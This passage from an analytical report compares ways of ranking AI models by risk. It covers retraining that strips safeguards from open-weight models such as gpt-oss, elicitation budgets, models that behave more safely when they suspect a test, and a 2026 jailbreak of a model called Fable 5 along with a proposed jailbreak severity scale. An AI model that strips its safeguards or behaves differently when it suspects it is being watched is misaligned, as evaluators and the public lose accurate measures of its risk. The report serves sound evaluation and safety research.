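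Politicians also draw overall conclusions. In a November 2026 report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the risks are increasing as the models become more capable, and that their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The step from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 clearly shows the rise in capability. But a judgment on Chinese models as a group leaves out differences that matter when choosing between them, such as GLM-5.2's greater resistance to hijacking.

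## Open-weight models and the gap between tested and possible ability

CAISI points out that users who run GLM-5.2 or any other open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well these hold up in tests. They can also train the model further in a harmful field or give it better tools. Tests of the released model may therefore greatly understate what a determined person could get it to do. This elicitation gap exists for closed models too, but their developers can still change or withdraw them.

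### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The first was whether attackers could retrain the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyber. The second was whether its release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. High is a threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

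In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They made a version that almost never refused requests, and further versions with extra training in biology or cybersecurity. The modified models kept their general ability. OpenAI did not release any of them.

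A released model's test score can understate what the model could do after retraining. On one test of open-ended questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored 0 because it always refused to answer, while a retrained version scored higher than human experts, who get about 20%. A risk index that included both the 0 and the refusal rate would count the same refusals twice, as low ability and as strong safeguards, and retraining would remove both the refusals and the low score they caused.

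Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss in biology with a version of OpenAI's o3 that does not refuse requests. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss was too.

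The extra training hardly improved cyber performance. The released model had never refused the cyber test tasks, so removing refusals could not help, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Every version scored below o3 on the hacking puzzles, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one on a live network probably could not do so unnoticed.

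On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological risk but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

OpenAI retrained only gpt-oss. DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 were tested as released, which underestimates their worst case, as the paper acknowledges. For the release decision, this error was on the cautious side, because retraining the other models would have raised their scores and reduced the risk gpt-oss seemed to add. The finding of a small marginal risk therefore still holds. But the results don't support ranking gpt-oss above Kimi K2, because a lead of a few points could disappear if someone retrained Kimi K2 too.

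Other limits of the study make gpt-oss look safer than it may be. The extra training dataset was fairly small, the tools were basic, and an attacker might gain more by restoring documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The result is also an upper bound only for 2025 methods, and the weights will remain available as new methods are developed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports more than 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month. It contrasts the model with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after outside testers found that the update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss, so the model's capability score needs a wider margin for future elicitation than a closed model's.

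The baseline for marginal risk has also changed. In the joint test NIST published in July 2026, Kimi K3 completed one simulated network attack in ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. The simulations differ from OpenAI's, so comparing the results doesn't measure progress exactly, but the failures of August 2025 no longer reflect what open models can do.

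### Compliance multiplied by ability

A month before the release of gpt-oss, FAR.AI published software for testing open-weight models with and without their safeguards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define a model's effective dangerous capability as

compliance with harmful requests × accuracy on WMDP

WMDP is the quiz on weapons-related knowledge that EuroSafeAI also runs. The "safety gap" is the difference between this product without safeguards and with them.

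In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter one. Most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests as released, and with up to 95% after FAR.AI removed their safeguards. If we use 5% and 95% for both models and multiply each rate by accuracy, the smallest model's score rises from 3% to 52% and the largest's from 4% to 81%. The gap between the scores with and without safeguards is therefore about 50 points for the smallest model and about 77 for the largest. Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern.

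With safeguards on, the two Llama models look almost equally harmless, although one is far more capable. Removing the safeguards reveals the difference and barely changes accuracy, so Meta's safety training seems to have mainly affected which requests the models refuse.

How fast the gap grows depends on the scale. Guessing alone earns 25% on WMDP. After correcting for this, the smallest model scores 40% and the largest 80%, so the largest is twice as capable instead of about 1.5 times. But the larger model has the wider gap on any scale that rises with accuracy, as long as compliance rises by about the same amount in both models. The percentages do not measure harm, however. A model that refused nothing and guessed every answer would score 25%, but it would not be a quarter as dangerous as one that answered everything correctly.

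Evaluators should compare open-weight models by their scores without safeguards rather than by the gap, because weak safeguards shrink the gap without making a model any safer. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, has a smaller gap because it complied with many more harmful requests as released than the other Llama models did. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was tested on. Its gap on those tasks is zero because it had no refusals to remove. The gap is more useful to a developer who wants to know how much of a model's apparent safety depends on safeguards that users can remove.

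Dombrowski and colleagues tested only two model families, both with fairly simple safeguards. They also note that their formula combines willingness to answer dangerous questions with knowledge shown on harmless ones. If models do worse on the dangerous questions, the formula overstates the danger. Removing safeguards sometimes lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses for larger models. Counting this loss would lower the smaller models' scores most and widen the gap between small and large models. According to FAR.AI's summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, the toolkit's small datasets may not reveal everything a model can do.

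Later work has looked for safeguards that survive retraining. Casper and colleagues argue that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so developers can only make this take more work. One of the more promising approaches is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Several studies have substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological risks this way. But OpenAI cut some of the biology data for gpt-oss by about half and found that it did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that cut. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter, and find that the effects of removing whole scientific fields last better than those of removing, say, toxic language. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the safeguards of open-weight models as relatively easy to remove.

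Ranking models by risk is simpler when attackers can retrain every model on the list. Compliance is then close to 100% for all of them, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and the evaluator doesn't need to put refusal rates and capability scores on the same scale. The ranking depends only on the capability scores, so it is more important that they are comparable.

### How much effort changes a score

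The UK AI Security Institute has measured how much scores depend on the computing budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models more tokens per attempt than evaluators usually allow. The table shows the average gains.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
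| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

For the two tests with large gains, the spread in gains across models was almost as large as the average gain, so a bigger budget could change their ranking. The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems.

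Feedback also raised scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, retrying added 9.3 points when models didn't know whether their answer was right, and 25.2 points when they did. An attacker can see whether an exploit works but usually gets no such feedback when asking for advice on biology, so the appropriate test conditions depend on the harm.

Testing cyber ability with a small token budget misses much of what models can do. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. It also estimates that the best models succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks requiring up to about 2 hours of skilled human work with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and up to about 14 hours with 50 million.

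Newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones, so tests with a small computing budget understate the gap between them. UK AISI's trend for the past year's models is about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If the length of task that models can handle seemed to double every five months with the smaller budget, it would double about every three with the larger one. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance in simulated network attacks rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in computation and did not level off.

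More computation doesn't always help, though. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on about 81% of the hacking puzzles it failed. Doubling its limit to 5 million tokens hardly raised its score, so running out of tokens isn't a clear sign of hidden ability. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets improved results on hacking puzzles but not meaningfully on defensive security tasks. Evaluators therefore can't correct for the elicitation gap by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

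Unequal testing effort can easily reverse a ranking. Suppose model A scores 50 after weeks of work on prompts and tools, while model B scores 45 on a quick test. If the same work would add 10 points to B's score, B would reach 55 and overtake A, so A's five-point lead came from the evaluators' effort. If A could also gain 3 points, B would need to gain more than 8 to overtake it. The evaluator sees only the 50 and the 45, and usually doesn't know how much either score could still rise.

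Developers' incentives make this worse. A company that advertises its model's coding skill has a strong incentive to draw out the best performance, but when it tests for dangerous abilities, less effort produces a more reassuring result. OpenAI worked harder to draw out dangerous abilities from gpt-oss than from its rivals' models, which is one reason its conclusion is credible.

### When a model recognises a test

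Even a well-funded test can mislead if the model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is hard to detect, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models. In all six, internal activity could be used to tell test questions from ordinary conversation more accurately than chance. At least 94% of each model's answers showed no sign of this awareness, and the internal activity hardly predicted which answers did show it. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge one frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

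Models often behave better when their reasoning mentions a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI-controlled robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If the suspicion caused the difference, a model with these two rates that suspected a test in 20% of hazardous episodes would act unsafely in 36% of them overall. A model with the same two rates that suspected a test in 80% of episodes would act unsafely in 27%, and would rank as safer only because it was better at spotting tests.

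A model's suspicion that it is being tested may not be what causes it to refuse, because an obvious hazard may both make an episode look like a test and make the instruction easier to refuse. In one episode, DeepSeek's model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, then carried out the instruction anyway.

Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested have had mixed results. According to the FAR.AI talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, when Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or deleting statements about a test had small effects at most. Both results could be right if these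 statements are only a by-product of recognizing a test, since deleting a sentence such as "this looks like a test" would then leave the recognition in place.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. Compliance also depends heavily on what the model thinks is being tested. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B's compliance rate was 24 to 46 points higher when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability rather than a test of its limits.

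Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* that no single correction can account for models' awareness of being tested. In their study of 37 open-weight models, framing a request as hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 points. The most worrying finding for rankings comes from the research company Goodfire and UK AISI. As *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* summarises it, newer open-weight models mention tests more often, which inflates their measured safety. Comparisons with older models would therefore favour the newer ones.

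### Two errors in the same direction

An evaluator who puts too little effort into a capability test misses tasks the model could have solved and scores its capability too low. With too little effort in a safeguard test, the evaluator misses attacks that would have worked and scores the safeguards too high. Because risk rises with capability and falls with better safeguards, both errors make the model look safer than it is, and they compound each other.

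Suppose a model solves 40% of dangerous tasks in testing but could solve 60% with better elicitation. It complies with 10% of harmful requests under the weak attacks used in testing and 30% under strong ones. Multiplying the test results gives a risk of 4%, but the true figure under a determined attacker is 18%. Testing understates capability by a factor of 1.5 and compliance by a factor of 3, so it understates risk by a factor of 4.5.

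Weak attack testing can also reverse a ranking of safeguards. A model that falls to 3 out of 1,000 jailbreaks may well be better protected than one that withstands all 20 jailbreaks tried on it. Attacks on the first model succeeded 0.3% of the time, while 20 failed attacks on the second are compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%.

Mistakes in the test software also tend to make models look safer than they are. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) lists defects its team found in their own pipeline, six of which inflated apparent safety. The paper warns that "No attack succeeded is what a broken safety evaluation returns by default". Such a result also gives evaluators no reason to look for the mistake.

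Some testing errors make models look riskier than they are. In the same pipeline, an automatic judge counted 61% to 70% of answers to harmless prompts as successful jailbreaks, which makes safeguards look too weak. Models that saw the test questions in training can get scores that overstate their ability. But these errors don't reliably offset the effects of low effort, because they have different causes and may affect different models.

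If testing is equally weak for all models, every estimate will be too low, but their order may still be right. The ranking is more likely to be wrong if a test happens to suit one model better than the others. Anthropic makes this point about its own searches for misbehaviour, where a model may show a lower rate partly because the team hadn't found the situation most likely to make it fail.

### Equal budgets, ranges and upper bounds

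McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal token budgets, across a wide range that includes large ones, which is expensive. UK AISI's cyber suite has 71 tasks, so five attempts at each with a limit of 50 million tokens could use up to 17.75 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million, that would cost $17,750 per model, compared with about $890 at a limit of 2.5 million. Some budget increases barely improve scores. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the limit by 14 million tokens per attempt added 0.3 points.

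Two models given the same number of tokens may cost very different amounts to run, as Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did in UK AISI's network attack. For attackers with a fixed amount of money, equal spending is the fairer comparison. The same tools and prompts may also suit one model better than another, and an evaluator who tailors them to each model has to judge whether each received equal effort.

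Evaluators can also report a range, or a curve that shows the score at each budget. *Beyond Success Rate* takes a finished run and works out whether the model would have succeeded under a lower limit, so one long run yields results for every smaller budget without further runs. The low end of the curve is informative about poorly funded attackers and the high end about well-funded ones. In the earlier example, the evaluator might report 50 to 53 for A and 45 to 55 for B. Reporting these ranges is more honest than ranking A first, but it leaves the pair unranked, and wider ranges leave more pairs unranked.

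Upper-bound tests, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, estimate the most a capable attacker could achieve. They suit irreversible decisions, such as releasing weights. They need access to the weights, skilled staff and a lot of compute, and they create a more dangerous model that the evaluator must then protect. Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to repeat the process for every rival, so their study is strong evidence about whether gpt-oss crossed a threshold but weaker evidence about its rank. *CT0* (2026) warns against putting the best of many attempts on the same axis as a single attempt on a fixed budget. An upper bound is also only the best result so far, and a later attacker may exceed it.

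UK AISI is working on testing methods that need less compute. It wants to find the smallest budget beyond which a model solves no new tasks, and to predict results on large budgets from results on small ones. Neither method would address models that recognise when they are being tested. The Singapore Consensus lists evaluations that still work on such models as a research priority.

Until such methods exist, evaluators can save money by concentrating on models with close scores. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview leads GLM-5.2 by 36 points, about three times the largest average gain in McFadyen and colleagues' table, so better elicitation of GLM-5.2 is unlikely to close the gap. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 by less than 3 points on the same test, and slightly better elicitation of either model could change their order.

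## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the jailbreak severity scale

When testers get past a model's safeguards, someone still has to judge how much harm an attacker could do with the same method. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed on this judgment for Claude Fable 5, and the model went offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic then began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies.

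### From release to return

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the White House's letter reached Anthropic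 at about 5:30 p.m. and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says export controls had never before been used to restrict an AI model.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, but only to a small group of known users. That order is reasonable if risk depends on who can use a model as well as what it refuses.

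Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens the model's inputs and outputs. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post does not claim this. CAISI belongs to the department that ordered the controls, so its researchers' favourable view is notable, but a published test report would be better evidence than Anthropic's summary.

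### Could other models have done the same?

According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Anthropic first responded that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The administration said the jailbreak report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. The two sides also disagreed about Anthropic's conduct. *fable 5 is back the government in the loop* (2026) cites a Tom's Hardware report in which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the controls.

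Anthropic later tested other models on the findings in Amazon's report. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the single exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

This is an argument about marginal risk. If an attacker can get the same findings from Opus 4.8, a jailbroken Fable 5 adds no risk for that task, and suspending it doesn't stop the attacker. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system passes the request to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws.

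Anthropic does not say in its post how much direction the other models received or how many attempts they needed, and both matter to the comparison. Confirming a flaw in a known location is much easier than finding one in a large program. A model that finds a flaw once in fifty tries "could identify" it, but would be much less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time.

The more serious worry is that the same bypass might work on harder tasks. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. A request to search a program for flaws can look the same whether the program contains an ordinary flaw or one that only Fable 5 could find. A bypass that works for the first search may therefore work for the second. Anthropic's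 classifiers partly address this because they also check outputs and could stop an unusually dangerous finding as it appears.

Ordinary findings, meaning flaws that weaker models could also find, are only weak evidence that a bypass is narrow. Suppose the bypass works on hard tasks too, and one in five of the flaws it turns up is beyond weaker models. Five findings would still all be ordinary with probability 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%. Someone who started with a 50% chance that the bypass was broad should lower it to about 25% after seeing five ordinary findings. If the testers searched only programs with ordinary flaws, the estimate should stay at 50%.

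A better test would apply the technique to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but it doesn't describe such a test.

The officials' position also has a problem, because a breach can't be sufficient grounds for suspending a model when testers find breaches in practically all of them. The universal jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute found for GPT-5.5 in April didn't lead to export controls. CNAS notes that Fable 5's model card also reported a jailbreak, which the institute developed in hours for single exchanges and extended to agentic work in days. Treating Amazon's narrower finding as worse than the GPT-5.5 jailbreak means judging that Fable 5's greater capability outweighs the breach's narrower scope. CNAS argues that the government had no established process for making this trade-off between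 capability and safeguards.

Outsiders still can't see how the government would decide the next case. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities, but *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government is not releasing it publicly.

Anthropic had a strong interest in a low rating because its two newest models were offline. It also ran the comparison itself, and five of the eight models that reproduced the exploit were its own. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains more generally that developers contest the severity of what FAR.AI reports to them and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Anthropic's result may still be right, and anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could check it fairly easily.

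Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the findings were harmless, but weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless. A short restriction while someone tested the bypass on harder tasks would have been defensible. But a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards doesn't explain why the controls also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had a version with fewer safeguards.

### How the severity scale works

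In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools or models do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences if misused |
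| Breadth | How many distinct targets or tasks does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a confidential report | Already public |

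The draft separates skill in hacking, which it considers under capability gain, from skill in using language models, which it considers under ease of weaponisation. A jailbreak scores higher on capability gain if it helps expert hackers and not only novices.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The assessor can raise the provisional level but not lower it, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon.

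Anthropic illustrates the scale with three versions of an example about Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two versions, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when by assumption no other tool or model can. Those jailbreaks rate as more severe than the one in the third version, where a present-day model finds the same flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes an example at the other extreme, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks and rates CJS-4.

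On this scale, most of the Fable 5 dispute is about the score for capability gain, where a small disagreement can greatly change the result. Anthropic's tests suggest a gain of zero, which would make the Amazon jailbreak CJS-0. An official who thought the technique might work on harder tasks could give it 1. If the jailbreak scored 2 on each of the other three axes, it would still be CJS-0 under Anthropic's score, but its total would be 7 under the official's.

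The draft also has no fixed set of tasks for assessors to try. Without one, a technique may look narrower than it is if its finders tried it on only three easy targets. CNAS proposes a procedure that would help. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants and test them on models from across the industry. They would then judge how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it survives long agentic tasks, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. CJS has no direct counterpart to the judgement about long agentic tasks. CNAS does not combine its four judgements into a number.

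### A moving baseline

In the Log4Shell example, the model does the same thing each time, and the rating falls because other tools have improved. Lowering the rating makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond today. But a CJS-3 from 2026 and one from 2028 wouldn't describe the same ability, so nobody could use the ratings to tell whether jailbreaks were becoming more dangerous.

A moving baseline can also hide the gradual build-up of risk that Bengio and colleagues warn about. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline is more consistent but may hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

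With CJS, developers can lower the ratings of future jailbreaks by releasing more models. Anthropic released both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, for example, and once Opus 4.8 can find a type of flaw, a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to find it has little or no capability gain. One remedy would be to publish two scores for capability gain, one against current tools to guide the response and one against the tools of a fixed date to show the trend.

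### The software scale behind it

Resilient Cyber points out that Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS ratings also run from None and Low to High and Critical.

A CVSS score is calculated from answers to multiple-choice questions. One question is how close an attacker must get to the target. Version 3.1, from 2019, assigns 0.85 to an attack over the internet, 0.62 to one from a neighbouring network, 0.55 to one that needs local access to the machine and 0.20 to one that needs physical contact. The formula multiplies this number by the numbers for three other questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account, and then adds a term for the damage.

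In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University objected that this is arithmetic on ordinal categories. Internet attacks are easier than local ones, but that ordering doesn't justify giving local access a value of exactly 0.55. The choice of values affects rankings. If the attacks are otherwise equally easy, a flaw that needs local access and gives an attacker complete control scores 8.4, while one that works over the internet and exposes and alters all data without interrupting service scores 9.1. If local access counted 0.80 and a neighbouring network 0.82, the four access options would keep their order, but the local flaw would score 9.6 and rank above the other.

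Their second objection was that people mistake severity for risk. A severe flaw poses little risk if nobody can reach the program it is in, so a moderate flaw that criminals are already exploiting may be more urgent. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that using CVSS severity alone to decide which flaws to fix does no better than choosing at random.

FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, has replied to both points. Its user guide for version 3.1 states that CVSS measures severity, not risk. Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaced the old formula. Its designers sorted the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and ranked the groups using experts' comparisons. This largely answers the first objection, because the ranking now comes from judgements about whole flaws rather than from numbers attached to each answer. Version 4.0 also labels scores to show whether they include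 information about actual threats and the user's own systems.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA went further and stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS. It now uses a decision tree, the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which grew from work by Spring and colleagues. Assessors answer questions such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and their answers determine the action without any adding or multiplying.

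### Which objections carry over

The objection to arithmetic on ordinal categories applies to CJS, which adds the scores from four ordered lists. Anthropic could respond that if every point stands for a multiplication, adding points is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them, and a product doesn't depend on the units of each quantity. But this defence works only if a point stands for the same factor on every axis. The two invented jailbreaks in the table have equal totals, so they receive the same provisional level wherever the boundaries between levels lie.

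| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponisation | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

If each point triples a jailbreak's seriousness, K and L are equally serious. If a point of capability gain makes a jailbreak ten times as serious and other points still triple it, K is 37 times as serious as L. If only a point of discoverability has the tenfold effect, L is about three times as serious as K. The draft gives no evidence for any of these values. Experts could avoid assuming them by comparing whole jailbreaks in pairs, as they did for version 4.0 of CVSS.

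0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a different jailbreak score, has almost the opposite problem, because it doesn't measure whether the answers give an attacker anything new. It combines the share of vendors that a jailbreak affects (weighted at 25%), the share of models it affects (15%), the share of subjects to which it adapts (30%) and how faithfully the answers meet the request (30%). In one example these are 60%, 70%, 67% and 80%, and the result is 6.95 out of 10. Adding shares is more defensible than adding ordinal scores, although the weights are still a choice. But a jailbreak that worked on every vendor, model and subject, with perfect answers, would score 10 even if every answer was in a public textbook.

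CJS is less open to the second objection than CVSS was, because it scores discoverability and ease of weaponisation, which both affect how likely an attack is. It still leaves out deployment context. Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot with an agent that has access to a company's production systems, and argues that the same jailbreak is a categorically different event in each. Deployment context matters most to a company worried that someone will turn its own agent against it. The main worry with Fable 5 was attackers using the model through their own accounts, and the tools available to any one customer's agent matter much less to those attackers.

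The consequences of a wrong rating depend on what people use the scale for. Anthropic proposes to use it to decide how to respond to jailbreaks, and says it will start preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe ones. It accepts that any scoring method will be imperfect, but argues that even an approximate common language is useful. That seems right for sorting reports by urgency. But if governments suspended models automatically at CJS-3, a one-point disagreement could take a model offline.

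Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies whose models it covers will have little credibility, and would prefer the work to merge with an existing project at OWASP, a nonprofit for software security. Its author is a founding member of that project, so he also has a stake in who owns the scale. Ferreira reported that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which resemble three of the four CJS axes. The forum is broader than a single company, but its members are developers, so the conflict of interest remains.

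### From rating a jailbreak to ranking a model

A CJS level describes one jailbreak. To compare models, an evaluator would need to combine the ratings of all the jailbreaks known for each, and the scale has no rule for that. Suppose model G has one CJS-3 jailbreak and model H has twenty at CJS-1. If each level is five times as serious as the one below, G's jailbreak counts as much as 25 at CJS-1, and G has the worse record. H has the worse record if the multiplier is four, because G's jailbreak then counts as much as only 16. Anthropic's phrase for the difference between levels, "several times", fits both multipliers.

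The number of known jailbreaks also depends on how hard people have looked. Anthropic now invites researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the reporting platform HackerOne. If the programme works, Fable 5 will have more known jailbreaks than a model nobody is testing, and it will become safer as Anthropic fixes them. A fair comparison would need equally thorough searches of each model, such as those behind FAR.AI's dollar costs, and ratings against the same baseline. The evaluator would also have to know how long each jailbreak stayed usable and how many people could have used it.

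Even then, the ratings wouldn't cover harmful help that a model gives without a jailbreak. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive work in the government tests, so an attacker wouldn't need a jailbreak for that work. A count of severe jailbreaks could therefore make the model with the weakest safeguards look the safest.

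## Risk levels in company policies and the European reference-model rule

Developers also grade whole models. Before a release, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each compare a model's dangerous abilities with capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an independent evaluator, found such thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. The resulting levels, such as "High" and "Critical", work poorly for comparing models across companies because each company designed its levels to decide what protection its own models need.

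### Thresholds and the safeguards they trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases the risk that an existing route leads to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model could create an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

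OpenAI tests for these levels with a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. The level therefore describes what the model can do without its safeguards, and two models rated High may have very different safeguards.

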